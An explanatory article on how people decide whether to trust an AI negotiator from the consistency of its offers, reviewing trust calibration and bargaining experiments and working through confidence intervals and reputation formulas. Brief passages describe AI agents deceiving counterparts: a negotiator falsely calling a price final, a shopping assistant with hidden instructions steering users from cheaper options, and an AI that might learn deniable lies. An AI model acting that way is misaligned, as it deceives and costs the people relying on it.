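# How people judge whether to trust an AI negotiator from the consistency of its behaviour

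## What is trust in an AI negotiator, and when is it well calibrated?

An AI negotiator is a software agent that makes and answers offers for a person or a firm. Many now run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, so they can argue for a price as well as propose one. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), a trade-press report, describes companies using them to negotiate contracts with suppliers. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) also lists dispute resolution and customer service as uses. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents acted for both buyers and sellers in a week-long classified-ads marketplace for the AI company's San Francisco staff.

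Someone negotiating with an AI often knows little about it beyond its behaviour. She sees a series of offers, and perhaps the prices it quoted to other people last month, and must decide from these whether to believe it when it says it can go no lower. Whether a steady record should raise her trust depends on what "trust" and "steady" mean, and each word can mean several things.

### One buyer and a shop's AI

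A buyer wants a used bicycle from an online shop where an AI negotiates the price. The AI asks for 500 and she offers 400. It then comes down to 490 and she goes up to 430. Each has made a concession, which is a move from one's own last offer towards the other side's position. The AI is her counterpart, the party she is negotiating with, and the shop is the AI's principal, the party it acts for.

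Each side has a reservation price, the worst price it would accept rather than walk away. Suppose the buyer's is 520, because another shop sells the same bicycle for that, and the shop's is 380. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and the difference of 140 is the surplus to divide. At 450 they get 70 each, while at 500 she gets 20 and the shop gets 120. As long as price is the only issue, the surplus is fixed, so whatever she gains the shop loses.

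The shop can also offer delivery, which is worth 40 to her and costs the shop 10. If the shop delivers and she pays 25 more, each side gains 15 and the surplus grows from 140 to 170. Trading across several issues therefore gives the parties some reason to tell each other what they care about, whereas dividing a fixed sum mostly rewards keeping quiet. Trading across issues also makes a record of prices harder to interpret. A shop that quotes 475 to one customer and 500 to the next looks erratic to anyone who doesn't know that the second price included delivery.

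Neither side can see the other's reservation price. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports 2,160 supply-chain negotiations, run with nine AI models, that depend on this kind of private information. The experimenters varied whether the buyer's demand was high or low and how patient the parties were. In the theory they tested against, patience helps determine whether a rational party tells the truth or "pools", which means acting exactly as a party with different private information would. Pooled offers are completely consistent because they stay the same whatever the party's private information is, so they reveal nothing about that information.

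### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Definitions of trust in machines usually start from research on autopilots and industrial controllers. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of that research, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow, such as accepting an offer or giving up haggling because the AI has stated a limit.

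A model from social psychology separates trust from the actions it may lead to. Beliefs shape an attitude, such as trust, which shapes an intention, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. A buyer may trust a shop's AI but walk away because she is short of cash. Another may strongly distrust it but accept its offer of 450 because she has checked three other shops. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, similarly argue that people at work can cooperate without trust when something else removes the risk. An accepted offer is therefore rather weak evidence that the buyer trusts the AI.

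In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants rated how much they trusted an AI system and also played a trust game with it. Each player had 100 points, convertible into money, and could send any number of them to the AI. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the AI then chose how much to return. A player who sent 40 points gave the AI 120 and ended with the remaining 60 plus whatever the AI returned. Players were told that the AI aimed to maximise its own points. The paper treats the amount sent as a behavioural measure of trust, but in Lee and See's terms it is reliance. A player who likes gambling might send a lot while trusting the AI very little.

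This game is closer to bargaining than most settings in the trust literature, because the AI's payoff competes with the player's. But it lasts only one round, so the player has no record of earlier behaviour to judge. No published experiment seems to have varied only the spread of an AI counterpart's offers and then measured trust, so evidence about steady offers has to come from related settings.

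### When trust fits its object

Trust is well calibrated when a person trusts an agent as much as it deserves. Lee and See open with examples of too much trust and too little. Pilots trusted an autopilot and did not take over as it crashed their Airbus A320, while some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost some of the benefit. The bicycle buyer would be over-relying if they believed a "final price" of 480 when the shop would take 400, and under-relying if they turned down 420 because it looked like a trick.

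More trust is not automatically better. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) argue this for technology in general. In their surveys on police facial recognition and face-scan payments, they treat the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible warning sign.

A person's trust can be right on average and still not help her tell true claims from false ones. Suppose the shop's AI declares a final price in ten negotiations, and the claim is true in six of them. One buyer gives every claim a 60 percent chance of being true. Another gives each of the six true claims a 90 percent chance and each of the four false ones 15 percent, which also averages 60 percent. Only the second buyer can tell when to keep bargaining. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how well a person's trust separates more trustworthy cases from less trustworthy ones.

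Trust can be specific in two ways. It has functional specificity when it depends on what the AI is doing, as when a buyer believes the AI about delivery dates but doubts it about price floors. It has temporal specificity when it changes as the AI changes, for instance after the shop rewrites the AI's instructions.

All of this assumes a standard for how much trust the agent deserves. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers apply calibration to many decisions where no such standard exists, or where it shifts while the person is deciding. This objection mostly doesn't apply to haggling over one price, because the shop has a lowest price it will accept, even if the buyer cannot see it, and in a laboratory the experimenter sets it. Outside the laboratory, though, the buyer may never learn whether the shop would have gone below its "final"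 price, so her trust can be badly calibrated for years without her finding out. The objection applies more to negotiations over many issues, because a buyer may discover only halfway through that she cares about delivery.

Benk and Sokol also complain that studies largely measure calibration through reliance, such as how often people follow the AI's recommendation. That measure would be of doubtful value when the AI is the other party in a negotiation, since a buyer who accepts every first offer has not shown good judgement just because some of the offers were good.

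### What the agent does, how it works, whose ends it serves

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into three bases. *Performance* is what the agent does and has done, including its reliability and predictability. *Process* is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it. They link purpose to benevolence and to the old question in persuasion research of whether the other party has a motive to lie.

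A list of past offers is information about performance, but people usually draw inferences from it about the other bases of trust, as Lee and See expect. A buyer may infer from steady prices that the AI follows a rule, and from the rule that the shop deals fairly. The second inference is much weaker, since a shop can apply an exploitative rule consistently. Lee and See also note that trust based on an understanding of the agent's motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliable performance, so a buyer who knows only the past offers has the more fragile kind.

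Applying "performance" to bargaining is a problem because Lee and See use it to mean competence at achieving the *operator's* goals. An AI that gets 500 for a bicycle the shop would have sold for 380 performs very well for the shop, but not for the buyer.

People also bring assumptions about a counterpart's purpose from dealing with other people. In the bargaining experiments of *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), human players kept proposing fair trades although the incentives did not require fairness. The paper suggests that they assumed their counterparts were people who also valued fairness. That belief may be poorly calibrated when some counterparts are AI agents.

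### Why a counterpart is not an adviser

Lee and See describe an agent that acts "on behalf of the person" who trusts it. That fits an autopilot or an assistant that recommends a bicycle, but not the shop's AI, which acts on behalf of the shop. An adviser should share the user's goal, so if its advice serves her badly, something has gone wrong, but a counterpart that makes her a bad offer may be working as intended. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) calls an AI agent in this role a "contender" and gives negotiation as an example.

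Developers even have reason to make such agents resist the person they are negotiating with. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that an agent acting for a principal must stay loyal when the other person flatters it, pressures it or invents a deadline to win concessions the principal never authorised. A buyer should therefore expect less goodwill from the shop's AI the better it meets that standard.

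She may still be able to trust it to be predictable and truthful. These qualities are separate from generosity and from each other. An honest hard bargainer states its real floor and refuses to move until it gets a good price. Mayer and colleagues argue that predictability alone is not trust, because a party that can be counted on to ignore other people's needs is predictable, but nobody would willingly be vulnerable to it. Their example is a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Employees can predict the boss's reaction, so they keep the news to themselves.

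*Models of Interpersonal Trust* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006) discusses a model in which trust and distrust vary independently, so a person can trust a party in some respects and distrust it in others. Other researchers instead put the two at opposite ends of one scale. Under either model, the bicycle buyer needs to judge separately whether the AI's statements are true and whether its prices are good.

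A single trust score can hide differences between those judgements. The questionnaire that Beltrão and colleagues use averages nine items on four topics, including competence and benevolence (the perception that the technology acts in the user's best interest). A buyer who judges the shop's AI accurately might rate it high on competence and low on benevolence, and her average would then look like moderate trust.

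The older findings should be applied with care for the same reason. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) observes that most trust research examines systems that recommend or inform, and far less examines systems that act. Chiou and Lee (a different Lee), in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, point out that earlier work presumes an operator supervising a machine. Their alternative emphasizes how well a machine responds to the people it works with. That sounds more like negotiation, but one of their criteria is that the machine puts shared goals first. A buyer and a shop's AI share an interest in closing a deal at some price between 380 and 520, but they have opposing interests in where the price falls within that range.

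The label on a piece of software does not determine whether it acts as an adviser or a counterpart. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers a shopping assistant whose hidden instructions favour certain sellers and withhold options even when a lower price is available. The user takes it for an adviser, but it is partly a counterpart. This mistake can cost the user money, because people are less wary of advisers. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites consumer research in which people were more likely to scrutinise a recommendation once its commercial motive became salient.

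### Four things "consistent" can mean

The most obvious kind of consistency is low *offer variance*, meaning that the agent's offers in similar situations stay close to their average. The situations must be similar because people expect different prices for a new bicycle and a rusty one.

Whether an AI makes *regular concessions* depends on how its offers change within a single negotiation. An AI that lowers its price from 500 to 490, 480 and then 470 concedes regularly, but one that goes from 500 to 499, 460 and then 458 does not, even if it repeats that exact sequence with every customer.

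*Word-offer consistency* is the match between what a negotiator says about its limits, aims or strategy and what it then offers. An AI that says its lowest price is 480 and then offers 465 is inconsistent in this sense.

*Stability over time* is whether the negotiator still behaves the same way months later. A shop can swap the underlying model or change its instructions overnight, and the offers may be the buyer's only sign of the change.

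An AI negotiator's behaviour can easily be consistent without its statements being reliable, or the reverse. An AI might open at 500 with every customer, drop by 10 each round, call 480 its final price, and then sell at 470 to anyone who pushes. If it did this for a year, its offers would barely vary between customers, its concessions would be regular and its behaviour would be stable, but its claim about the final price would be false every time. Another shop might pass on daily changes in its costs and have its AI state the true lowest price each morning. That AI's prices would look erratic, although everything it said would be reliable.

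### Two sellers with the same average

Suppose seller A has asked 500, 502, 498, 501 and 499 for the same model of bicycle on five occasions, and seller B has asked 440, 560, 470, 530 and 500. Both sellers' prices average 500. The usual measure of spread is the sample standard deviation. To calculate it, we square each price's distance from the average, add the squares, divide by one less than the number of prices, and take the square root. The squares add up to 10 for A, which gives about 1.6, and to 9,000 for B, which gives about 47.

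A is far easier to predict than B. Guessing 500 each time would have missed A's ask by 1.2 on average and B's by 36, so this record gives a buyer good reason to feel sure that A's next ask will be close to 500. But if a fair price is 450, the even split of the surplus, A asks about 50 too much every time, and a buyer who felt sure that A's price was good would be over-trusting it. Lee and See's review reports that small unpredictable faults can damage trust more than large constant ones, so people may well trust A anyway.

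Whether they should depends partly on their alternatives. Suppose the buyer with a reservation price of 520 accepts any first ask below it and otherwise walks away. Over the five occasions, she would have bought from A every time and gained 20 on average. She would have bought from B three times, at 440, 470 and 500, and gained 30 on average, counting the two occasions when she left with nothing. A buyer who needs the bicycle today and has no other shop to go to pays 500 on average at either shop, but at B she might have to pay 560.

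## Do people treat an offer differently because an AI made it?

A shop's AI and a shop assistant could both ask 450 for the same bicycle. If the buyer reacts differently to the two, some of what looks like a response to the AI's record may just be a response to its being an AI. Researchers have studied this since at least 2003, often with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money. The other player can accept the split or reject it, in which case both get nothing.

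*Personality engineering with AI agents* calls the evidence on human and AI counterparts "mixed", which is fair. People seem to offer less to an AI, but they are less consistent about what they accept from one. The most informative experiment on acceptance used an AI that hardly ever changed its offer.

### Ten rounds of bargaining in Osaka

For *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people, mostly students, bargain in a laboratory at the University of Osaka in March 2026. Each played ten rounds of a game in which two players divided 100 points. In each round, the first player proposed a split, and the second accepted it or made a counterproposal. A first player who rejected the counterproposal made one last proposal, and if the second player rejected that too, both got nothing.

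Delay reduces the value of both players' points, especially the second player's. If they agree at the second stage, the first player's points keep 60 percent of their value and the second player's keep 40 percent. If they agree at the third stage, the points keep 36 and 16 percent.

If both players care only about their own points, working backwards shows how strong this makes the first player. At the last stage, the second player should accept almost anything, so the first player can expect nearly 100 points, worth 36 after the discount. At the second stage, she therefore has to offer him 60 points, which are also worth 36 to him (60 × 0.6). That leaves her 40, worth 16 to her (40 × 0.4), so he can open by offering her 16 and keep 84. But 388 of the 390 opening offers that people made were higher than 16.

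The experimenters formed three groups of 26. People in the first group bargained with each other and got a new random partner every round. The second group bargained with GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, and knew that the AI's points would go to nobody. The third group also bargained with GPT-5.4, but the AI's points could become a participant's pay. Each participant in that group was equally likely to receive her own points from one randomly chosen round or the points that an AI in her role had won from someone else. Being generous to the AI could therefore raise another participant's pay but not her own.

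First movers offered an average of 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to the AI. They offered about the same, 38.3, when the AI's earnings might go to a person. The gap was clearer in even splits, which first movers proposed in 27 of 130 rounds against another person, 9 of 130 against the AI, and 11 of 130 against the AI whose earnings might go to a person. First movers also earned more against the AI, an average of 56.3 points compared with 51.4 against people, partly because fewer rounds ended without a deal.

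Fu and colleagues call an opening offer unfair if it gives the responder less than 50 points. Responders accepted 85.3 percent of unfair offers from other people and 86.0 percent of those from the AI, so the AI label seems to have made no difference overall. They accepted 97.6 percent when the AI's earnings might go to a person.

That last jump is large, but the evidence for it is weaker than the number of decisions suggests. Each percentage comes from 102 to 129 decisions by only 26 people, so one stubborn participant can account for several rejections. A regression that allows for this still finds the effect, though with less certainty than a simple comparison of the percentages.

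### The AI that kept offering 40

In the second group, GPT-5.4 opened by offering 40 points in 128 of 130 rounds. Its other two opening offers were 16 and 64, which account for all of the sample standard deviation of about 3 points. In the third group, the AI opened with 40 in 125 of 130 rounds. Participants saw about five of its opening offers on average, so many saw only offers of 40.

The experimenters gave the AI the rules and told it to earn as many points as possible, but didn't tell it to be consistent. It had no memory of earlier rounds, so it chose 40 independently each time. They later asked the same model for 260 more opening offers, with one added instruction to explain its reasoning. It offered 40 in only 75 percent of them and 16 in 10 percent. A participant who had seen the AI offer 40 five times could not have known how much that consistency depended on the wording of the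 prompt.

People's acceptance of the AI's unequal offers went up and down during the first five rounds and then stayed close to 100 percent. In the human pairs, acceptance changed only modestly. There was no clear difference between the two in the first five rounds. Over the last five, people were significantly less likely to accept an unequal offer from a person than from the AI, even allowing for the size of the offer.

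Fu and colleagues suggest that perceived intent explains this. As people gain experience, they may come to see a person's low offer as a deliberate breach of fairness and keep punishing it, while an AI's low offer seems less intentional and less blameworthy. The questionnaires partly support this explanation. People who had played the AI reported less anger and disappointment, and fewer of them said that they had rejected or retaliated against unfair offers. But the experimenters asked only the two AI groups whether the opponent's behaviour reflected intentions. Without matching answers about human opponents, it is a reasonable guess, but still a guess, that the less angry players also saw less intent.

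The AI's consistency would also explain this pattern. Someone who gets an offer of 40 for the fourth time may conclude that this opponent always offers 40 and that rejecting it achieves nothing. Participants in the human group met a new partner each round and saw a range of offers, so they had no fixed offer to learn. Rejecting an offer might also teach that partner to offer more next time, even if that offer went to somebody else. If this explanation is right, people would treat a person who offered 40 every time the same way they treat the AI.

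A third explanation is that people learned the arithmetic. A responder can never gain by rejecting 40 in this game, because even to match those 40 points at the second stage, she would have to keep all 100 and have the other side agree to get nothing. She can gain by rejecting a lower offer. If she turns down 20, for example, she comes out ahead if she then keeps more than 50, and everyone had to pass a quiz that included this case before playing. Since the AI nearly always offered 40, its opponents faced the same easy decision repeatedly, while people in the human pairs had to judge a new number each time.

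The same arithmetic weakens one of the paper's smaller findings. All 18 rejections of the AI's offers were costly, meaning that the responder's counterproposal would have left her with fewer points than the offer she had turned down. In the human pairs, 11 out of 15 rejections were costly. Fu and colleagues connect costly rejections with punishing unfairness, though they urge caution because the numbers are small. But after an opening offer of 40, any counterproposal that gives the other side even one point is costly by this definition. The result was almost guaranteed because the AI always offered 40.

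The design can't separate these explanations, because the AI was steady and the human opponents varied. Separating them would take two more groups, one facing a person who always offers 40 and one facing an AI whose offers vary around 40. If perceived intent explains the difference, people should accept more offers from both AIs than from both humans. If steadiness explains it, they should accept more from the steady opponents, whether human or AI. The arithmetic explanation also predicts an advantage for the steady opponents, so the experimenter would have to check whether people's responses to the same offer depended on earlier offers.

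These results don't show that people came to trust the AI. After the ten rounds, participants rated how much they felt they could trust their counterparts, and the three groups' ratings didn't differ significantly. People reported about as much trust in an almost perfectly steady AI as in a changing series of people. This is only weak evidence that steadiness doesn't affect trust, because groups of 26 can reveal only fairly large differences, and distrust of AI might have offset some benefit of being predictable. Before playing, the two AI groups had also rated how trustworthy and how predictable they expected the AI to be, but neither rating predicted who would accept its unequal offers.

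Accepting an offer in this game doesn't require much trust. The AI made no claims about its limits, and once a participant accepted 40 points, the AI couldn't take them back. Its record was mainly useful for judging whether holding out might bring a better offer in a later round.

### The same moves under two labels

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, isolated the effect of the AI label by having people make every move. They had 2,234 people in the United States bargain in groups of three, with each opponent marked on screen as "Human" or "AI". Nobody knew how their own position was labelled. In each of ten rounds, the group had two minutes to divide 12 points, which lost value every second. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing.

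In groups that mixed the labels, players marked as AI earned about 73 pence a round and those marked as human about 88 pence, a difference of about 18 percent. Part of the difference arose because "AI" players were included in fewer final agreements (83.5 percent, compared with 88.2 percent for "human" players), but most of it came from worse terms in the deals that did include them. The gap was there even when all three players had agreed to the split.

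Players who were labelled human, and who faced one opponent labelled "human" and one labelled "AI", treated the two differently from the start. Their opening offers averaged 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". The opponents under both labels were people drawn from the same pool, so a real difference in how AI systems bargain can't explain the gap.

The groups and labels stayed the same for all ten rounds, and Godazgar and colleagues found little evidence that the gap changed over that time. Participants saw more and more of how the supposed AI played, which was exactly how a person would play, but this didn't noticeably help the player labelled as AI. That counts against the idea that people use the label only until they have seen some behaviour, though more consistent behaviour might have had a greater effect. About 9 percent of participants said afterwards that they had doubted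 whether the "AI" players were really AI, so a few may have ignored the label.

The Osaka experiment found a gap in the same direction, as did experiments led by the behavioural researcher Fabian Dvorak at the University of Konstanz. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports that more than three thousand people played five kinds of two-player games for real money. In the ultimatum game, according to Fu and colleagues, people offered less when a language model decided whether to accept. People therefore proposed less to an AI, or to someone using one, in three experiments with quite different rules. The buyer in the bicycle shop might likewise open at 380 with the AI but at 400 with a shop assistant.

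### Refusing an AI's offer, or refusing to deal with it

The evidence on how people respond to an AI's offers is much less clear. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* reports that in a 2003 ultimatum-game experiment by Sanfey and colleagues, people rejected unequal offers more often when they came from a person than when a computer generated them. They still rejected many of the computer's offers, even though no other person would have gained from the unequal split, so dislike of getting less can't be entirely about punishing someone.

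Borthakur, Diep and Plaks (2025) found the reverse in *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts*. Their participants played 21 rounds of the ultimatum game, receiving offers that were fair, favoured them or favoured the other side. They rejected offers that favoured the other side more often when an AI had made them. They were also less likely to reject offers in their own favour from an AI, perhaps because taking too much from a machine bothered them less.

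Repetition alone can't explain why this result differs from Osaka's, since both experiments ran for many rounds. The pattern of offers might explain it. The AI in Osaka offered 40 almost every time, so participants had no reason to think it could do better. In the 21-round game, people saw fair and even generous offers alongside the bad ones, so a bad offer from the AI looked avoidable. If that is right, varied offers would hurt an AI more than a person, perhaps because people forgive inconsistency more easily in a person than in a machine. Nobody has tested this. Rejection also has different effects in the two games. In Osaka the responder could still make a counterproposal, while in the ultimatum game a rejection ends the round and both players get nothing.

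Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024), in *Ultimatum bargaining*, found that people mostly treated an algorithm much as they treated a human opponent. The study used single offers and varied how the algorithm worked. One version imitated human behaviour and another tried to maximise its gains, and some participants got no explanation of the algorithm. People generally responded the same way in all these cases. Knowing how the algorithm worked, which Lee and See count as a basis for trust, hardly changed what people did, perhaps because a person facing a single offer can see exactly what she will get.

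A single offer also gives people nothing to learn from. In the early rounds in Osaka, people accepted unequal offers from humans and the AI at similar rates, which resembles Ozkes and Hanaki's result. A gap appeared only in the later rounds, and averaging over all ten rounds nearly hid it. Studies that end after one offer may therefore miss a difference that takes several rounds to develop.

People can also avoid the AI before it makes an offer. In *For What It's Worth* (Erlei, Das and colleagues, 2022), the responders among the 480 participants could choose to bargain with a person, a person with an AI adviser, or an AI acting alone on behalf of a person who did nothing. Most chose a human opponent, and responders demanded more to agree to a deal with the autonomous AI.

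The experimenters also paid participants to predict accurately how each kind of opponent would behave, so they could compare each person's choice with their own forecast. Most people who expected to earn more with the human chose the human. Those who expected to earn more with the autonomous AI overwhelmingly avoided it anyway.

This result is compatible with Osaka, where people readily accepted the AI's 40 points. Erlei and colleagues' participants chose between kinds of opponent, while those in Osaka had no such choice and decided only between 40 points now and probably fewer later. Someone who would have paid to avoid the AI could still accept its offers once she was assigned to it. Similarly, a shopper picks a shop before she starts to haggle, so an experiment that measures only the haggling will miss everyone who went elsewhere.

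### Imagined negotiations and real ones

Two further studies asked people to imagine a negotiation, with opposite results. *Employment Negotiations With an Algorithm?* (Sondern, Arnhold and Hertel, 2025) examined how job applicants might react if an AI negotiated for the employer. According to Fu and colleagues' summary, participants expected less trust and less satisfaction when negotiating with an AI than with a human. Giving the AI an avatar did not remove the difference.

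The failure of the avatar fits later work on real conversations. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* tested chatbots on 2,400 people in six countries. Some versions had a name, a human-looking icon and an informal tone. Some were also warmer and asked friendly follow-up questions. These changes made the chatbot seem more human but did not raise trust everywhere, and a design that helped in one country could do harm in another. The participants were having ordinary chats, so the result applies only loosely to bargaining. Still, it suggests that a finding from Japanese students or American online workers may not hold for everyone.

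*Bargaining with algorithms* (Shen and Jin, 2024) found a more favourable reaction to offers from an algorithm. According to Fu and colleagues, people in its imagined consumer negotiations adjusted their counteroffers less when an algorithm made the offer than when a person did, and they thought the algorithm's offer was more accurate and better informed. The effect was especially strong among people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds.

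Both findings could be true of the same buyer. She may expect to dislike dealing with the shop's AI and doubt that it will treat her well, but still assume that it has data on thousands of bicycle sales and can value the bicycle accurately. That assumption could cost her money, because an AI that can work out the exact market price can still ask for more. If she treats its price of 500 as an estimate of the bicycle's value rather than an opening offer, she will push back less than she should.

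A weakness of imagined negotiations is that participants lose nothing by being deferential or suspicious. Sondern and colleagues' participants reported what they expected to feel, while the Osaka participants reported their trust after ten rounds with money at stake. Their trust did not differ significantly between human and AI opponents. Experience may have reduced the difference, but it is just as plausible that the Osaka sample was too small to detect one, or that people react differently to a job negotiation because it is far more personal than dividing 100 points.

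In *Haggling with a bot*, Chen and Huang (2026) studied human retailers negotiating wholesale price and quantity with suppliers played by a language model. Fu and colleagues report that the outcomes mostly resembled those known from negotiations between people. But when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could only exchange structured offers, the AI suppliers got higher wholesale prices and a larger share of the gains.

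We can't tell from Chen and Huang's result whether the retailers treated the AI differently. The price may have been higher because the AI bargained harder than a human supplier would, or because the retailers resisted it less. Godazgar and colleagues avoided this problem by having people negotiate under both labels, so their experiment didn't test how real AI systems bargain. Chen and Huang's combined result is arguably more useful to a retailer deciding whether to negotiate with a supplier's AI.

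### Who gets the AI's money

In Osaka, people rejected 18 of the AI's 129 unequal opening offers when its points were worthless, but only 3 of 126 in the third group, where its points might pay another participant. People in that group had only an even chance of being paid for their own points, so rejecting an offer of 40 points cost them, on average, half as much as it normally would. If anything, this should have made them more willing to reject. They presumably accepted more often because a rejection might take money from a real person.

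The experimenters told participants that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, but left them to work out that their choices could affect someone else's pay. In a questionnaire afterwards, 24 of the 26 said they had known this, although 15 said it had not influenced their decisions much. They saw the AI as no more human and no more deserving of fairness than the second group did. So their higher acceptance rate probably reflects concern for the person who might be paid rather than trust in the AI.

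This concern did not make first movers more generous, as the offers of 38.2 and 38.3 show. Fu and colleagues suggest that the first player's strong bargaining position outweighed it. A simpler reason may be that many people are willing to offer less and take the points for themselves, but unwilling to reject an offer of 40 and destroy points that somebody could have had.

Godazgar and colleagues also varied whom the AI served, telling some groups that the AI players were autonomous agents and others that they were acting for people who had delegated their decisions. Players marked as human earned about 16 pence a round more than "AI" players described as autonomous, and about 15 pence more than those described as delegates. Being described as a delegate may have helped slightly, but there is little sign that it did. This contrasts with the higher acceptance rate in Osaka, but it fits the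 first movers' offers there, which didn't rise either. The "AI" players' losses came largely from receiving smaller shares, and a human beneficiary doesn't seem to make people hand over more.

Ozkes and Hanaki did find that people were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person. In an ultimatum game, giving up money could mean offering more as a proposer, which helps that person, or rejecting an offer as a responder, which hurts them. Offering more would be kinder than anything the Osaka first movers did, and rejecting more offers would be the opposite of what the Osaka responders did.

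In Erlei and colleagues' experiment, the AI always acted for a person, yet most people still avoided it. But each of the three options included a human who could earn money, so choosing a different opponent did not eliminate anyone's earnings, as rejecting an offer in the Osaka experiment could.

The third group in Osaka is the closest to real bargaining in one respect, because a shop's AI always works for somebody. But the beneficiary in Osaka was a fellow participant, probably another student in the same room, and a buyer may care much less about a shop's profits. Her refusal also destroys much less than it did in Osaka. If she walks away from the bicycle at 480, the shop can still sell it to the next customer, so she has little reason to accept a poor offer for the shop's sake.

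## What can a record of past offers show about the next one?

Someone in the Osaka experiment who had seen the AI offer 40 points five times in a row would have expected it to offer 40 again. To judge whether people trust such a record too much or too little, we need to know how much a careful observer could have concluded from it. The calculation is the same for a human negotiator as for an AI, but it differs between prices and statements. A buyer can calculate the average and spread of a shop's prices, but she can only count how often claims such as "480 is my lowest price" held up, because each claim is either true or false.

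### Averages, spreads and the next price

Seller B's five asking prices averaged 500, with a sample standard deviation of 47. Suppose B's prices vary independently around a fixed average and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. *Small Sample Sizes*, a set of CUNY course notes, shows how to calculate a confidence interval, or plausible range, for that true average. We divide the standard deviation by the square root of the number of prices, then multiply by a factor that allows for the small sample. That factor is 2.78 for five prices and 95 percent confidence. The result is 59, so B's true average probably lies between 441 and 559.

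The spread needs a different calculation, which uses the chi-squared distribution. Bath MASH's *Interval estimation for the variance* explains the method. For B, it gives a range of 28 to 136 for the true standard deviation. That range is about as wide in money as the range for the average, but its top is almost five times its bottom, compared with only 27 percent higher for the average.

This uncertainty about the standard deviation matters when the buyer judges whether a new price is suspicious. If B asks 600 next time, 100 above the average, the price would be very surprising if the standard deviation were 28 but routine if it were 136. Even thirty prices with the same sample standard deviation would only narrow the range for the true value to between 38 and 64.

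A prediction of the next price must allow for both uncertainty about the average and the ordinary variation between prices. The 95 percent range for B's sixth price is 356 to 644. For seller A, whose standard deviation was 1.6, it is 495 to 505. Five steady prices are therefore good evidence about the sixth, as long as nothing has changed.

These formulas break down when every offer is identical. Five offers of 40 have a standard deviation of zero, which would mean that the AI could never offer anything else. A more sensible question is how often the AI could make other offers and still produce this record. An AI that offers 40 only 55 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of doing so five times in a row, so the record rules out little except AIs that offer 40 less often than that. When the Osaka experimenters asked the same model to explain its reasoning, it offered 40 only 75 percent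 of the time. At that rate, nearly one participant in four would see five 40s in a row.

The formulas don't suit a single negotiation either, because each offer depends on the one before. A seller who asks 500, 490, 480 and then 470 has an average ask of 485, but 460 is a much better guess for the next ask. The size of the steps may also be a clue to the seller's limit.

### Counting true and false statements

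For statements, the simplest method comes from online marketplaces, where strangers have to decide whether to trade with each other. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a rule that turns positive and negative feedback into a rating. Applied to a seller's claims, with *r* true statements and *s* false ones, the estimated chance that the next one is true is

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

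Before any evidence, the rule's estimate is one half. The rule starts from a flat prior, which treats every possible rate of truthfulness, from never to always, as equally likely. This works like adding one imaginary true statement and one imaginary false one to the count.

After nine true statements out of nine, the estimated probability that the next one is true is therefore 10/11, or 0.91. If the tenth is false, the estimate falls to 10/12, or 0.83. If it is true, the estimate rises only to 11/12, or 0.92. A single lie after a good record moves the estimate about ten times as far as another true statement would, even with no special penalty for lying.

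Jøsang and Ismail also give old evidence less weight, because an agent may change its behaviour. Each time new feedback arrives, the rule multiplies the earlier counts by a "forgetting factor" between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, nine true statements followed by a false one give an estimate of 0.77, compared with 0.83 without forgetting. Forgetting also keeps the estimate from approaching 1. With a factor of 0.9, it never rises above 11/12, however many true statements the agent makes.

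Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback from valuable transactions. In one of their examples, three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned by making honest sales and praising each other. The buyer became suspicious just in time. Jøsang and Ismail conclude that a reputation is an asset that its owner can cash in through one large fraud.

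A harder problem is that the bicycle buyer may never find out whether a "final" price was final. A buyer who counts every claim she hasn't disproved as true will overrate a careful liar. In a laboratory experiment on financial markets, the economist Marie Claire Villeval and her co-authors found that reputation can make this worse. When people could choose between detectable and deniable lies, concern for their reputation led them to switch to deniable ones. The participants were human, but an AI that a shop had optimised to avoid complaints might learn the same habit.

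### When twenty true statements teach nothing

A record can mislead even when every statement in it has been checked. Suppose that 90 percent of sellers always tell the truth, and the other 10 percent tell the truth about cheap things like bells and lights but lie about bicycles. A buyer checks twenty of a seller's statements about cheap items and finds them all true. The probability that this seller is honest is still 90 percent, because both kinds of seller would have the same record.

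Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be from an honest seller than from an opportunist. The odds that the seller is honest start at 9 to 1. Both kinds of seller were certain to tell the truth about bells and lights, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1, or a 90 percent chance that the seller is honest. Two hundred more such statements would not change that.

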